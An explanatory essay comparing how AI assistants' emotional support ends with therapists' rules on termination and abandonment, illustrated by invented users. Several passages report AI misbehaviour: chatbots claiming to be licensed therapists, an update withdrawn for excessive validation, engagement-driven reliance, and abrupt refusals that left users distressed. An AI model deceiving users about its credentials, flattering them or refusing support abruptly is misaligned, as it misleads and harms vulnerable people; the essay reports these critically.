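# How an AI assistant should end, decline or hand off emotional support

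## The ways an assistant's support can end

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most people use them to look things up or get work done, but some also talk to them about grief, loneliness or a troubled marriage, and some of these users return for weeks or months. The support an assistant gives can end with or without the user choosing it, and these endings differ considerably in who causes them and in what the user loses. Professional rules govern how psychotherapists end a treatment, but there is no settled equivalent for AI assistants.

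### How a series of chats becomes a relationship

Emotional support often grows by accident out of ordinary tasks on general-purpose assistants, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). For example, a user might ask for help with a difficult letter, explain why it is difficult, and get a sympathetic answer. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that long coaching or counselling conversations also occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else.

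One such exchange is connected to the next largely through memory. A language model by itself retains nothing from a finished conversation, so the product around it has to store information about the user and supply the relevant parts when a new chat begins. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT came to do this. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept short notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember this". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that picks out what seems useful from past chats, so that users no longer had to ask. The 2026 version relies mainly on that process and also updates old notes, so that in August a trip planned for July is recorded as one the user took. With this kind of memory, someone in mourning does not have to explain the death again.

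OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past conversations, and the summary that users can inspect may leave out things the system still uses. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own test of factual recall as 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, so about one test item in six still went wrong. Users can correct or delete ChatGPT's notes, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to the notes. The notes are stored separately from the transcripts, so a note may survive after the user deletes the chat it came from. If a user switches memory off, the old conversations remain, but ChatGPT no longer draws on them for personalisation.

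Availability also matters, since an assistant has no appointments or closing time and does not tire of a subject. One respondent quoted in *From the 2026 survey* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) wrote that AI "is always on standby". The center, at Elon University, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for personal or social purposes, and a fifth of them said it was at times more reliable than friends or family.

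The manner of the replies also stays fairly constant from night to night, as long as the same model and stored instructions produce them. Users add to this consistency themselves. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 19% had given it a name. 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, so if the assistant goes, some of them lose the only listener they had told.

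### Assistants, companion apps and therapy products

A companion app is a product built to act as a friend, partner or confidant. New York law calls the technology behind such apps an "AI companion" and defines it as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). The definition excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

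General-purpose assistants are hard to classify under that distinction. ChatGPT now has memory, and many of its users have personal conversations with it. Anthropic states that it did not design Claude for emotional support. Yet much of this support takes place on general-purpose products. All 354 participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) used generative AI for emotional support, and 74% used ChatGPT. Only 19% were receiving mental health care at the time, though 61% had received it at some point.

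A regulated therapy product would differ from either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sketched a hypothetical one, a chatbot that a healthcare provider prescribes to treat major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not currently in therapy. Unlike an assistant, it has a stated condition, a stated group of patients and a prescriber, so someone can say when treatment began and whether it has worked. Such products barely exist so far. When the law firm Steptoe reviewed the field in 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, none of them for mental health. In August 2026 the agency was still asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper announced that month (FDA, 2026).

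### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary widely, mainly because surveys ask about different uses. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites other surveys in which 16% of US adults used AI for companionship and 24% for mental health. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for "emotional purposes" every week.

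The Elon University figure is higher again, at 27% of adult internet users, but its definition is loose. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey in May 2026 through the polling firm YouGov, counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of these users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. The first group is roughly 6% of American adults online. These users were predicting their own feelings, and some will have overestimated or underestimated them, but 6% is closer than 27% to the share of people an ending could hurt.

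OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. Based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first figure meant about 1.2 million people. The same calculation gives about 1.2 million for emotional attachment.

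These estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people who do not have it than people who do, a problem OpenAI compares to one in medical screening. The attachment category is also narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's example of a concerning pattern is exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so a person who talks to ChatGPT every evening but otherwise lives as before might not count.

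Anthropic's 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from two weeks in April of that year found that 2.9% of them were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as for counselling, coaching, relationship advice or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. A Claude model classified the conversations, and it agreed with human raters on the type of conversation 84% of the time in a check of 100, according to the study's *Appendix* (2025).

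Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. That figure is not evidence of a doubling since the earlier study, because the category includes questions about careers and money and excludes people who only want to talk. Neither study followed individual users over time, so outsiders, at least, don't know how many people return to Claude night after night.

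### An invented case

Ruth, an invented example, is 61, and her husband died four months ago. She first used a general-purpose assistant to help write a letter to his bank. When she mentioned that she was not sleeping, it replied kindly, and she has talked to it most nights since, usually around eleven. Its memory is switched on, so it has stored her husband's name, the ward he was on, and the quarrel they had the week before he died. She has told nobody else about the quarrel. Her sister thinks she is managing, and her doctor has not asked how she is coping. Ruth goes to work, eats reasonably well and has no thoughts of suicide.

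Ruth would fall within Pew's 10%. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's measure would count her as attached, because her silence towards other people could mean that the assistant has displaced them or that she has always been this way.

### Five kinds of ending

The model may refuse to engage with something Ruth writes, either openly or by changing the subject, or it may close the conversation. It decides this in the moment, although the company has settled much of the matter beforehand through training and policy. Such refusals seem fairly uncommon. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, which included challenging users' harsh remarks about themselves, so outright refusals must have been rarer still. Ruth can usually start a new chat, with the stored notes still there, but she might not raise that subject again.

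An assistant that refuses often gives a telephone number, but it can also hand a user over to human help without refusing. The handoff is cold if Ruth only receives a name or a number, and warm if someone makes the connection for her. The company chooses which signs of distress should prompt a referral and which services to list, the model suggests the referral, and Ruth decides whether to call. The conversation can continue after a referral. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the model gives a frightened user with delusional beliefs the number of the US crisis line and then offers to keep talking. A referral can also fail because the user has no access to professional help. Some people in Anthropic's 2026 study told Claude that they were using AI precisely because they could not reach or afford a professional.

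The system may instead try to reduce the user's emotional reliance on it. Emotional reliance is dependence on an AI system for comfort or company, and it becomes a concern when it comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when it detects such reliance, and has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Researchers have begun to test how well models do this. The company makes the decision and the model carries it out, often without the user having asked, though a fifth of the Elon respondents had used AI to judge whether their own use was healthy. A gradual reduction that Ruth knows about is a wind-down, but she has to guess the reason if the replies merely become cooler.

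Ruth may also leave on her own. Perhaps she is sleeping again, or the replies have started to annoy her, or she misses a week and never goes back. Researchers who study treatment call an early departure dropout, though the word fits only loosely here because there was no course to complete. This is the only ending entirely up to the user, and leaving is easy because nobody is expecting her. For the same reason, nobody may notice if she has stopped because she is getting worse.

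Finally, the company may retire a model, change its tone, restrict what it will discuss, or shut down an app. Such an event is called a discontinuation, and the term includes a change of model that affects only the manner of the replies. Ruth's account, her transcripts and the notes about her husband could all survive an update after which the assistant no longer sounds like the one she had been talking to. A smaller change of this kind can happen in the middle of a conversation, since OpenAI moves some sensitive exchanges to a model it considers safer.

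Governments can force a company to withdraw or change an assistant. Anthropic has published a statement on a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that New York lawmakers have passed rules on companion chatbots that require age checks and prohibit features that simulate emotional relationships for minors. Under such rules, a fifteen-year-old could lose access to a chatbot they confide in, or lose the features that made it feel like company.

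## What professional codes require when a therapist ends treatment

If Ruth had taken her grief to a psychologist instead of an assistant, professional rules would have governed how the treatment could end. Therapists call the end of treatment "termination", whether the therapist, the client or both decide on it, and ideally they plan and discuss it beforehand. Abandonment means ending or interrupting care that a client still needs without reasonable notice or provision for other care. In *Termination and Abandonment*, Barnett and Coffman (2015) distinguish the two by whether the client is prepared for the end of treatment and for what follows it.

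Professional associations set the rules in codes of ethics. The American Psychological Association (APA) can expel a member who breaks its standards, and licensing boards can punish psychologists for the same conduct whether or not they are members. How the standards apply depends largely on the word "reasonable", which APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) defines as the prevailing judgement of psychologists who do similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known. This leaves some room for judgement, so two careful psychologists could end the same case months apart without either breaking a rule.

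### The psychologists' standards

Standard 10.10 requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it. They may also end it if the client, or someone with whom the client has a relationship, threatens or otherwise endangers them. Before ending therapy, they provide pretermination counselling and suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the actions of the client or a third-party payer, such as an insurer, prevent this.

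Pretermination counselling is the conversation before therapy ends, in which the therapist explains the ending, reviews progress and plans what follows. The standard does not specify its length or content. Half a session might be enough for a student who came six times about exam nerves, while someone who has come every week for four years may need a couple of months.

The exception matters most when a therapist is in danger. Barnett and Coffman read the standard as allowing a threatened psychologist to end treatment abruptly, with no termination process. This is not explicit in the standard, but a client who stalks a therapist has arguably made the usual conversation impossible. The psychologist could still mail the client a list of other providers.

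Two further standards cover interruptions. Under 3.12, psychologists make reasonable efforts to plan for their own illness, death, relocation or retirement, and for a client who moves away or runs short of money. Under 10.09, a psychologist who takes a job or signs a contract makes reasonable efforts to settle who will be responsible for the clients if that arrangement ends, and the clients' welfare must come first. Some of this planning happens before the psychologist meets any clients. A psychologist who works alone might, for example, arrange for a colleague to call her clients if she dies. The glossary of a draft code for counsellors, which the American Counseling Association (ACA) circulated in 2026, calls the legal document that sets out such arrangements a "professional will".

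These duties fall on the individual psychologist even where an employer controls the appointments, because the code does not bind the employer. In a comment below Barnett and Coffman's article, a therapist at a New Jersey non-profit wrote that her office manager had telephoned a client she had seen for 44 weekly sessions. The manager told him that the agency did not accept his new insurance, so he could pay for himself or transfer to another therapist. The therapist learned of the call from the client at the start of their next session. APA Standard 1.03 would require a psychologist in her position to tell the employer about the conflict with the code and take reasonable steps to resolve it.

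### Which versions apply

The APA is rewriting its ethics code but had not adopted a new one by August 2026, so the 2002 code, as amended in 2017, was still in force. The task force in charge was due to discuss the "current draft" at that month's convention, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

APA's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), released for comment, would let psychologists end a service before ending it is clinically indicated, as long as they first provide consultation or referrals. The 2017 standard neither allows this nor expressly forbids it. The draft would also add harassment to the grounds for ending a service, and would require psychologists to end a service that "may" harm the client, whereas the current standard requires this when the service is already causing harm.

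The draft protects clients less in one respect. It drops the term "pretermination counseling" from the standard and limits the duty to offer consultation or referrals to early endings. Read literally, the standard would not require a psychologist who stops because the treatment is failing to suggest anyone else, although the general duty to avoid harm would still apply.

The counsellors' code is also being revised. The American Counseling Association (ACA) opened its draft for public comment in spring 2026, and its governing board was to vote on the final text that autumn, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). A notice from ACA (2026) gives autumn as the publication date. The draft repeats the 2014 rules on termination almost word for word. The revised code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, AAMFT (2026), took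 effect on 1 January 2026.

### How the other professions compare

ACA (2014) requires counsellors to end treatment in nearly the same circumstances as psychologists. Unlike the psychologists' code, it also allows a counsellor to stop when a client does not pay the agreed fees. It explicitly forbids abandoning or neglecting clients, while Standard 10.10 does not use the word "abandonment". Where necessary, counsellors help arrange for treatment to continue during holidays and illness and after termination.

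The National Association of Social Workers allows its members to withdraw suddenly only in unusual circumstances, and they must take care to limit the harm. They may end treatment over an unpaid bill only if they have made the financial terms clear and discussed the consequences with the client, and the client poses no imminent danger to themselves or others. The counsellors' rule has no such conditions, although the ban on abandonment would presumably stop a counsellor from dropping a suicidal client over a missed payment.

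The American Medical Association's code requires doctors who withdraw from a case to notify the patient long enough in advance for the patient to find another doctor, and to help transfer care when appropriate. Doctors should also warn patients at the outset of any foreseeable obstacle to continuing care.

In Australia, the Psychology Board has regulated all psychologists under its own code of conduct since 1 December 2025. IAAP's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology* explains that the Australian Psychological Society's code still applies to the society's members. In New South Wales, the council that handles complaints applies the Board's code to conduct from 1 December 2025 onwards, according to HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026). Much like the American codes, the society's older code requires a psychologist who can no longer help a client to explain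 why the service has to end, take reasonable steps to protect the client's welfare, and offer to help the client find help elsewhere.

### Required, permitted and wrongful endings

Professional codes sometimes require a therapist to end treatment, so carrying on can break the rules. A client whose treatment does nothing still spends money and time on it, and it may keep them from something that would work. The therapist has a financial reason to keep a client who pays every week, and APA warns psychologists to guard against financial influences on their judgement. Long treatment is not a breach in itself. A client with recurrent depression may stay well partly because of a monthly appointment, and it is hard to know whether they still need the appointments without stopping them. Barnett and Coffman suggest keeping a written record of the goals and progress towards them, and asking a colleague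 for a second opinion.

A therapist does not need the client's agreement to end treatment. Therapists sometimes assume otherwise, which Barnett and Coffman call a misunderstanding, since no therapist has a duty to treat anyone indefinitely. Even when a therapist is required to end treatment, the ending needs preparation. A psychologist who concludes that the therapy is useless should not normally make that day's session the last.

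In some cases, a therapist may end treatment but doesn't have to. Threats are the clearest case, and counsellors and social workers may also end treatment for non-payment. Therapists may also leave because of retirement, parental leave or a move to another city, since the standards on interruption are written on the assumption that therapists will sometimes leave. The client may still need care in all these cases, so the therapist must still provide for what comes next, whatever the reason for leaving, except so far as the client's own conduct prevents it.

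Ending therapy is wrongful if the therapist skips that provision or has an improper motive. Barnett and Coffman's example of abandonment is a therapist who stops abruptly because the client can no longer afford the fees. This is compatible with the counsellors' rule on non-payment, because the therapist's fault is stopping abruptly. Psychologists may not end therapy to get round the ban on sex with a client's close relatives or partner, and social workers may not end it to pursue a social, financial or sexual relationship with the client.

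The ACA code bars counsellors from referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counsellor's own values. A counsellor who disapproves of a client's same-sex marriage, for example, has to seek training instead of referring the client. Such a referral could look like good practice to an outsider if the counsellor gave notice and a list of names, but the reason for it would still break the rule.

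### Declining a new client

A therapist owes much less to someone who has only asked for an appointment. Treatment has not begun, so the rules on termination do not apply, and the therapist usually need only decline politely and suggest where else to try. Doctors may also choose their patients, although the American Medical Association expects them to provide care in an emergency and forbids discrimination.

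Counsellors must not take on someone they lack the competence to help, and the ACA tells them to suggest suitable alternatives. Therapists' freedom to refuse is also limited. Psychologists may not discriminate unfairly on grounds such as age, religion or disability, and the ACA's rule about counsellors' personal values covers prospective clients as well as current ones. If a person already has a therapist, the APA asks psychologists to discuss the risk of confusion and conflict with the person before agreeing to provide services.

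It is less clear when a person becomes a client. Psychologists obtain informed consent "as early as is feasible in the therapeutic relationship", which implies that a relationship can exist before anyone has signed a form. Psychologists who give advice to the public online must take precautions against implying a professional relationship with the recipient. A short phone call about availability probably creates no duty to continue, but a therapist who backs out after listening to someone for three sessions and offering treatment would be ending a relationship.

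### A proper ending, step by step

Suppose Ruth's insurer will pay for twenty sessions with a psychologist. APA requires the psychologist to discuss the expected course of therapy, the fees and any limit that the financing is likely to impose as early as is feasible. Barnett and Coffman would also have the psychologist discuss planned absences, emergency contacts and how treatment will end at this stage. Ruth can then decide whether to begin therapy and, if she does, how much of the time to spend on the quarrel with her husband.

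None of these codes specifies a number of days' notice. The doctors' rule suggests basing the notice on how long the person would need to find someone else. Two or three weeks might be enough in a city where many therapists have openings, but a rural client facing a long waiting list could need months. With a limit of twenty sessions, Ruth's psychologist might bring up the ending again around the fourteenth.

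The psychologist also tells Ruth why the therapy is ending. Standard 10.10 does not list this separately, but a conversation about an ending can hardly work without it. Barnett and Coffman warn that clients who lose a therapist without a proper process may blame themselves. If the insurance is the only reason, the psychologist should say so, because Ruth may otherwise conclude that she has been too slow to recover or too dull to listen to.

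The therapist and client then review progress. Barnett and Coffman, drawing on a book by Joyce and colleagues, say this review aims to help the client acknowledge what the treatment has done, recognise the importance of the relationship, and look ahead to using what they learned. Ruth and her psychologist could compare how she sleeps now with how she slept in the first month, and talk about whether she has told her sister about the quarrel. They might also plan for the first anniversary of the death, which will fall after the last session.

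If Ruth still needs help, a psychologist can meet the wording of their standard by suggesting other providers, which amounts to a cold handoff. The ACA expects more of counsellors. When they transfer or refer a client, they have to complete the clinical and administrative steps and keep communication open with both the client and the new practitioner, which is close to a warm handoff. The therapist would normally need Ruth's consent before telling the new practitioner about her.

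Ruth may have to wait between her last session and her first appointment elsewhere, and she needs to know whom to call in the meantime. This could be a colleague of her therapist, a clinic's duty line or her own doctor. Barnett and Coffman say that failing to arrange such cover may be a form of abandonment even during treatment, for instance when a therapist goes on holiday and leaves no one in charge.

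Finally, the psychologist writes down what they discussed, the names she gave and the reason for the ending. Psychologists keep records partly so that a later professional can take over. They may not withhold records that a client needs for emergency treatment just because the client hasn't paid. Barnett and Coffman also recommend telling clients that they can get in touch again if difficulties return.

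Clients often leave without a planned ending. When a client drops out and the therapist believes they still need treatment, Barnett and Coffman advise the therapist to make a good-faith effort to reach them and to document the recommendation to continue, with the reasons for it. A letter is enough, and the client is free to ignore it.

### What a client must prove in court

A breach of the code does not by itself make a therapist liable for damages. APA states that it does not intend the code as a basis for civil liability, so a client who wants compensation has to bring a claim under the law of the state. American states word the test for abandonment differently, but a client generally has to prove five things:

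1. A professional relationship existed, so the therapist owed the client care.
2. The therapist ended or interrupted it, and the client did not choose to leave.
3. The client still needed treatment at the time.
4. The therapist did not give reasonable notice or a fair opportunity to find someone else.
5. The client suffered harm as a result.

Barnett and Coffman quote the notice requirement from *Capps v. Valk*, a 1962 Kansas case about a physician. The court held that a professional risks liability by leaving a case without giving the patient "such notice and opportunity to procure the services of another". Barnett and Coffman also conclude from this case and two later ones that therapists need not continue treatment they judge is no longer in the client's interests, even if the client disagrees. The three rulings come from Kansas and Oklahoma, so courts elsewhere may find them persuasive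 but do not have to follow them.

Harm is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose a therapist stops answering a depressed client's messages and the client is in hospital a month later. The therapist's lawyer will argue that the client was already ill and would have been admitted anyway. A client who felt deeply hurt but found a new therapist within two weeks would probably win little or no compensation. An ethics complaint can be easier to sustain because Standard 10.10 applies even if no one can prove that the client was harmed.

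### Restricting a client in a crisis

A therapist may have to set limits just when a client most wants support. She might refuse to keep a suicide plan secret, insist on a hospital assessment before the next session, or decline to take calls through the night. The APA code lets psychologists disclose confidential information without consent to protect a client from harm, where the law permits. The counsellors' code has a similar exception for serious and foreseeable harm.

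Sending a client for a hospital assessment is not abandonment, though the client may well feel abandoned. A therapist abandons a client only if she stops care without providing for other care, and a hospital assessment provides more care than a weekly appointment can. For the same reason, she can refuse to take calls at night as long as the client knows of an emergency service that will answer. If she switches off her phone and leaves a suicidal client with no alternative, she could be guilty of abandonment.

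The restriction also does not end the therapy. A therapist who no longer wants to continue when the client leaves hospital after ten days must still give the usual notice, explanation and referral.

### An example: a therapist who lacks the competence

Martin, an invented client, has seen a psychologist every week for five months about panic attacks, which have become less frequent. He then tells her that he has made himself vomit most days for years and fainted at work last week. She has never treated an eating disorder.

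The therapist deals with the fainting first, because frequent vomiting can disturb the heart's rhythm, and arranges for Martin to see a doctor that day. She then considers whether the eating disorder is within her competence, which APA bases on education, training, supervised experience, consultation and study. Psychologists may take on unfamiliar problems if they undertake the relevant training or consultation, so inexperience alone doesn't require her to refer him. But she decides to do so because his condition is physically dangerous and there is a specialist clinic in his city.

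She tells him this at their next session, explains that the clinic can do things she cannot, and makes clear that she is not sending him away for having told her. She gives him the clinic's details and, with his consent, writes to it. The panic treatment is helping and does not have to end at the same time. Psychologists cooperate with other professionals when that serves the client, so she and the clinic could both treat him for a while. If the clinic prefers to treat both problems, she plans a last few sessions to review what has helped with the panic.

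The clinic has a ten-week waiting list. If Martin's psychologist stopped now because she lacks the necessary competence, he would have no therapist while he waited. The code allows a psychologist with closely related training to provide treatment when appropriate services are not available, if she makes a reasonable effort to acquire the competence. In an emergency, she may help even without the necessary training until the emergency is over or a suitable service is available. Martin's psychologist keeps seeing him, consults a specialist, and relies on his doctor to monitor his physical health.

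Martin might also refuse to go to the clinic. A counsellor who lacked the competence to help him would then have to end treatment, because the ACA code requires this when a client declines suggested referrals. The psychologists' code has no such rule, so his psychologist would apply the general test of whether further sessions are likely to help him or are doing harm. If they still reduce his panic, she could continue treating only the panic and keep raising the referral. If they mainly let him put off treatment for a dangerous illness, she should end them with notice and give him the clinic's details in writing. It would have been abandonment if she had emailed him on the evening he told her, explained that she does not treat eating disorders, and done nothing more.

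## Where the comparison with a licensed therapist holds and where it fails

The rules on ending therapy assume that the client agreed to treatment, and that the therapist can lose her licence and has limited hours. Almost none of this applies to an AI assistant. Some of the rules depend on those assumptions and others only on the client's need, so each feature of therapy has to be compared separately.

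### What users and clients have in common

The comparison holds best for the user's experience. Ruth has told the assistant about the quarrel with her husband, as she might tell a therapist, and she would probably feel hurt if it suddenly declined to discuss him. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a user who reported "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation and left the user distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and compare it to a therapist's sudden withdrawal, which can revive old fears of rejection.

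Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* that users' emotions about losing an AI system altogether are genuine, even though the system feels nothing in return. They cite a study of human counselling in which clients felt less prepared, and more disappointed and worried, when the decision to stop was the counsellor's. Some of this probably applies to assistants, because such feelings depend more on what a person has confided than on the listener's qualifications.

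Both articles are viewpoints with no data of their own, and neither treats a chatbot's relationship with a user as equivalent to a therapist's relationship with a client. Ni and Yang concede that the chatbot relationship lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. Kelly and colleagues point out that a therapist and client ideally negotiate the ending, while an AI service often stops because of a business decision or an expired grant.

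### Consent and a treatment plan

A client knows that therapy has begun, but users of an assistant may not realize they are receiving emotional support, in which case they can't consent to its terms. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Most had drifted into this use from other tasks, and one noticed only when a conversation upset them.

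Without a plan there is also no agreed goal, so no one can say that the work is finished. That makes it hard to apply the rule about ending therapy once a client no longer needs it.

The duty to explain limits early still makes sense, but sign-up is the wrong time. Ni and Yang suggest that a system explain its role and safety rules once it detects that the user wants emotional support. Kelly and colleagues also recommend that services disclose at the start, and periodically afterwards, that they may end. They acknowledge that this could weaken the user's engagement, although time-limited psychotherapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones. A sentence or two about the assistant's limits in Ruth's second week would help her more than a clause in the terms she accepted when she wanted help with a letter to the bank.

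### A licence and a body that can discipline

Unlike a psychologist, a chatbot has no livelihood that a licensing board can take away. Illinois has responded by prohibiting AI systems from delivering therapy unless a licensed professional supervises them, according to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025). *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* summarises an argument by the ethicists Sedlakova and Trachsel that an AI cannot bear a therapist's ethical responsibilities because it lacks autonomy and consciousness. Even if they are right, the company that trains and sells the system can bear responsibilities, much as a hospital does.

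The moral case for warning people before they lose support, and explaining why, doesn't depend on licensing. Many helpline volunteers have no licence, yet helplines have rules on how to end a call. Licensing makes it possible to punish a therapist who gives no warning. Without it, users of an AI assistant have to rely on the company's goodwill or on the courts.

### Competence and the alternatives

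Martin's psychologist referred him because a specialist clinic could do something she could not. By the same reasoning, an assistant should refer nearly everyone to a therapist, if the therapist would help more and the user can get an appointment.

The evidence on the first condition is mixed. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety slightly, by 0.26 and 0.19 standard deviations, but had no substantial effect three months later. A trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, found significant improvements among its 210 participants. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that such studies mostly concern mild to moderate conditions and often exclude people at high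 risk. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* warns that, because therapy consists of talk, people can easily mistake a system that talks like a therapist for a competent one, which it calls a "mirage of competence".

Suhas BN and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient deliberately retells a traumatic memory and the distress is part of the treatment. A panel of three AI judges scored the replies. All four models acknowledged the patient's feelings almost perfectly, but at the highest severity three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, partly because they calmed patients who needed to stay with the memory. This is good evidence against letting these models conduct exposure therapy, but weaker evidence against letting them support Ruth, who mainly wants someone to listen.

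The second condition often fails. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of US therapists were not taking new patients, and a 2025 figure that put the average wait for behavioural health services at 48 days. One of their participants could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. If an assistant had refused to talk to this person and recommended a therapist, they would have lost imperfect help and got nothing in its place. Martin's psychologist kept seeing him while he waited for the clinic, and an assistant has at least as much reason to keep talking to a user who is looking for something better.

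### Limited hours

When a therapist keeps seeing a client who has recovered, someone else has to wait. This is the therapist's main practical reason to end treatment, and it hardly applies to software. Ruth's conversations use some of the company's computing power, but they don't take another user's place. Kelly and colleagues prefer some form of continued access to even the best-planned ending.

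*Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy* suggests that an anxious patient could come to depend on constant reassurance from continuous, on-demand care, which it describes as unprecedented in healthcare. In *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the psychologist Daniel Katz describes a client who kept asking ChatGPT whether he had been wrong to leave his ex. It told him every time that he had been right, but the relief never lasted. In their sessions, Katz points out the pattern and helps him tolerate the doubt.

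This is one case, told by someone whose profession competes with ChatGPT, but the pattern is well known in the treatment of anxiety. The pattern is a reason for the assistant to stop giving the man reassurance. The assistant could still talk to him about his ex, so it doesn't need to end the support as well.

### The provider's feelings

*How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* argues that human therapists can care for others, whereas machines can only simulate care. If an assistant has no feelings or body to protect, the main reason for letting a therapist leave a dangerous client does not apply to it. It is not settled whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, so a company might let a model leave abusive exchanges as a precaution. Kelly and colleagues suggest treating hostility towards an AI as a possible sign of distress and having a human clinician review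 it.

Some users choose an assistant because it can't get tired of them. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study worried that friends "get fatigued" by someone who always complains. A refusal may be especially painful for such a person, because it comes from the one listener they thought would not tire of them.

### Revenue from continued use

A company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason to keep its users, just as a therapist has one to keep a paying client. With a flat monthly fee, an extra conversation may cost the company money, but a user who has grown attached is more likely to renew. Vecchione and colleagues argue that these systems are optimised for engagement, and that constant availability and automatic validation deepen users' reliance. They mention an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. OpenAI later admitted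 that it had not considered the problem a serious enough safety concern to block the launch. The conflict of interest is clear even though a study of 18 people cannot show how common such reliance is.

The rule against prolonging useless treatment to make money should therefore apply to companies too. A company may also have a selfish reason to end support too early, because a distressed user is a legal and reputational risk.

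### Finality

A user can open a new chat seconds after an AI assistant refuses a request, whereas a client can't just return to a therapist who has ended treatment. The refusal is more like a therapist declining to discuss something in one session than like ending treatment, so weeks of notice would make no sense. The assistant should still explain the refusal, because Ni and Yang think an abrupt one could discourage people from seeking help again, from AI or from other people.

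By contrast, when a company closes a service or replaces a model, the loss can be final. A new chat won't bring back the service or the old model's manner, so a duty to give notice should apply here.

### Identity and location

A psychologist normally knows who her client is and can arrange an urgent assessment. Clark (2025) points out in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* that therapy chatbots typically cannot alert parents or authorities, so they can only express concern and list resources. The company that runs the chatbot may have an email address and a rough location, but the user could be travelling or have given a false name. In a crisis, most of what an assistant can do has to happen in the conversation, which is a strong reason not to end it.

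Following up is also harder to justify for an assistant. A therapist who writes to a client who has dropped out is usually acting out of concern. If Ruth stopped using the assistant and got a message saying it missed her, she could reasonably take the message for advertising.

### One decision for millions of users

A therapist decides about one client at a time, but a company can change the rule for all its users at once. Roughly 1.2 million people a week may show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If a new rule wrongly cut off 1% of them, it would affect about 12,000 people in its first week, far more than a careless therapist could harm in a career.

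No clinician could review so many cases. Kelly and colleagues describe a "scalability paradox" in which organisations deploy these tools because clinicians are scarce, then propose safeguards that need clinicians. They instead want safeguards that can run automatically, with human review added where it is available. One advantage of scale is that a company can test a refusal on thousands of simulated conversations before a real user sees it. In place of a therapist's judgement of each case, the company has a duty to test its policy and monitor the effects.

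### The danger of treating an assistant as a therapist

Following clinical rules could make an assistant look like a clinician. Clark, posing as troubled teenagers, asked ten chatbots whether they were real therapists, and three presented themselves as licensed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) would treat labels such as "therapist" as deceptive advertising when the product does not meet professional standards. Even without such a label, if the assistant told Ruth that it was time to review her progress before their work ended, it would imply that she had been in treatment.

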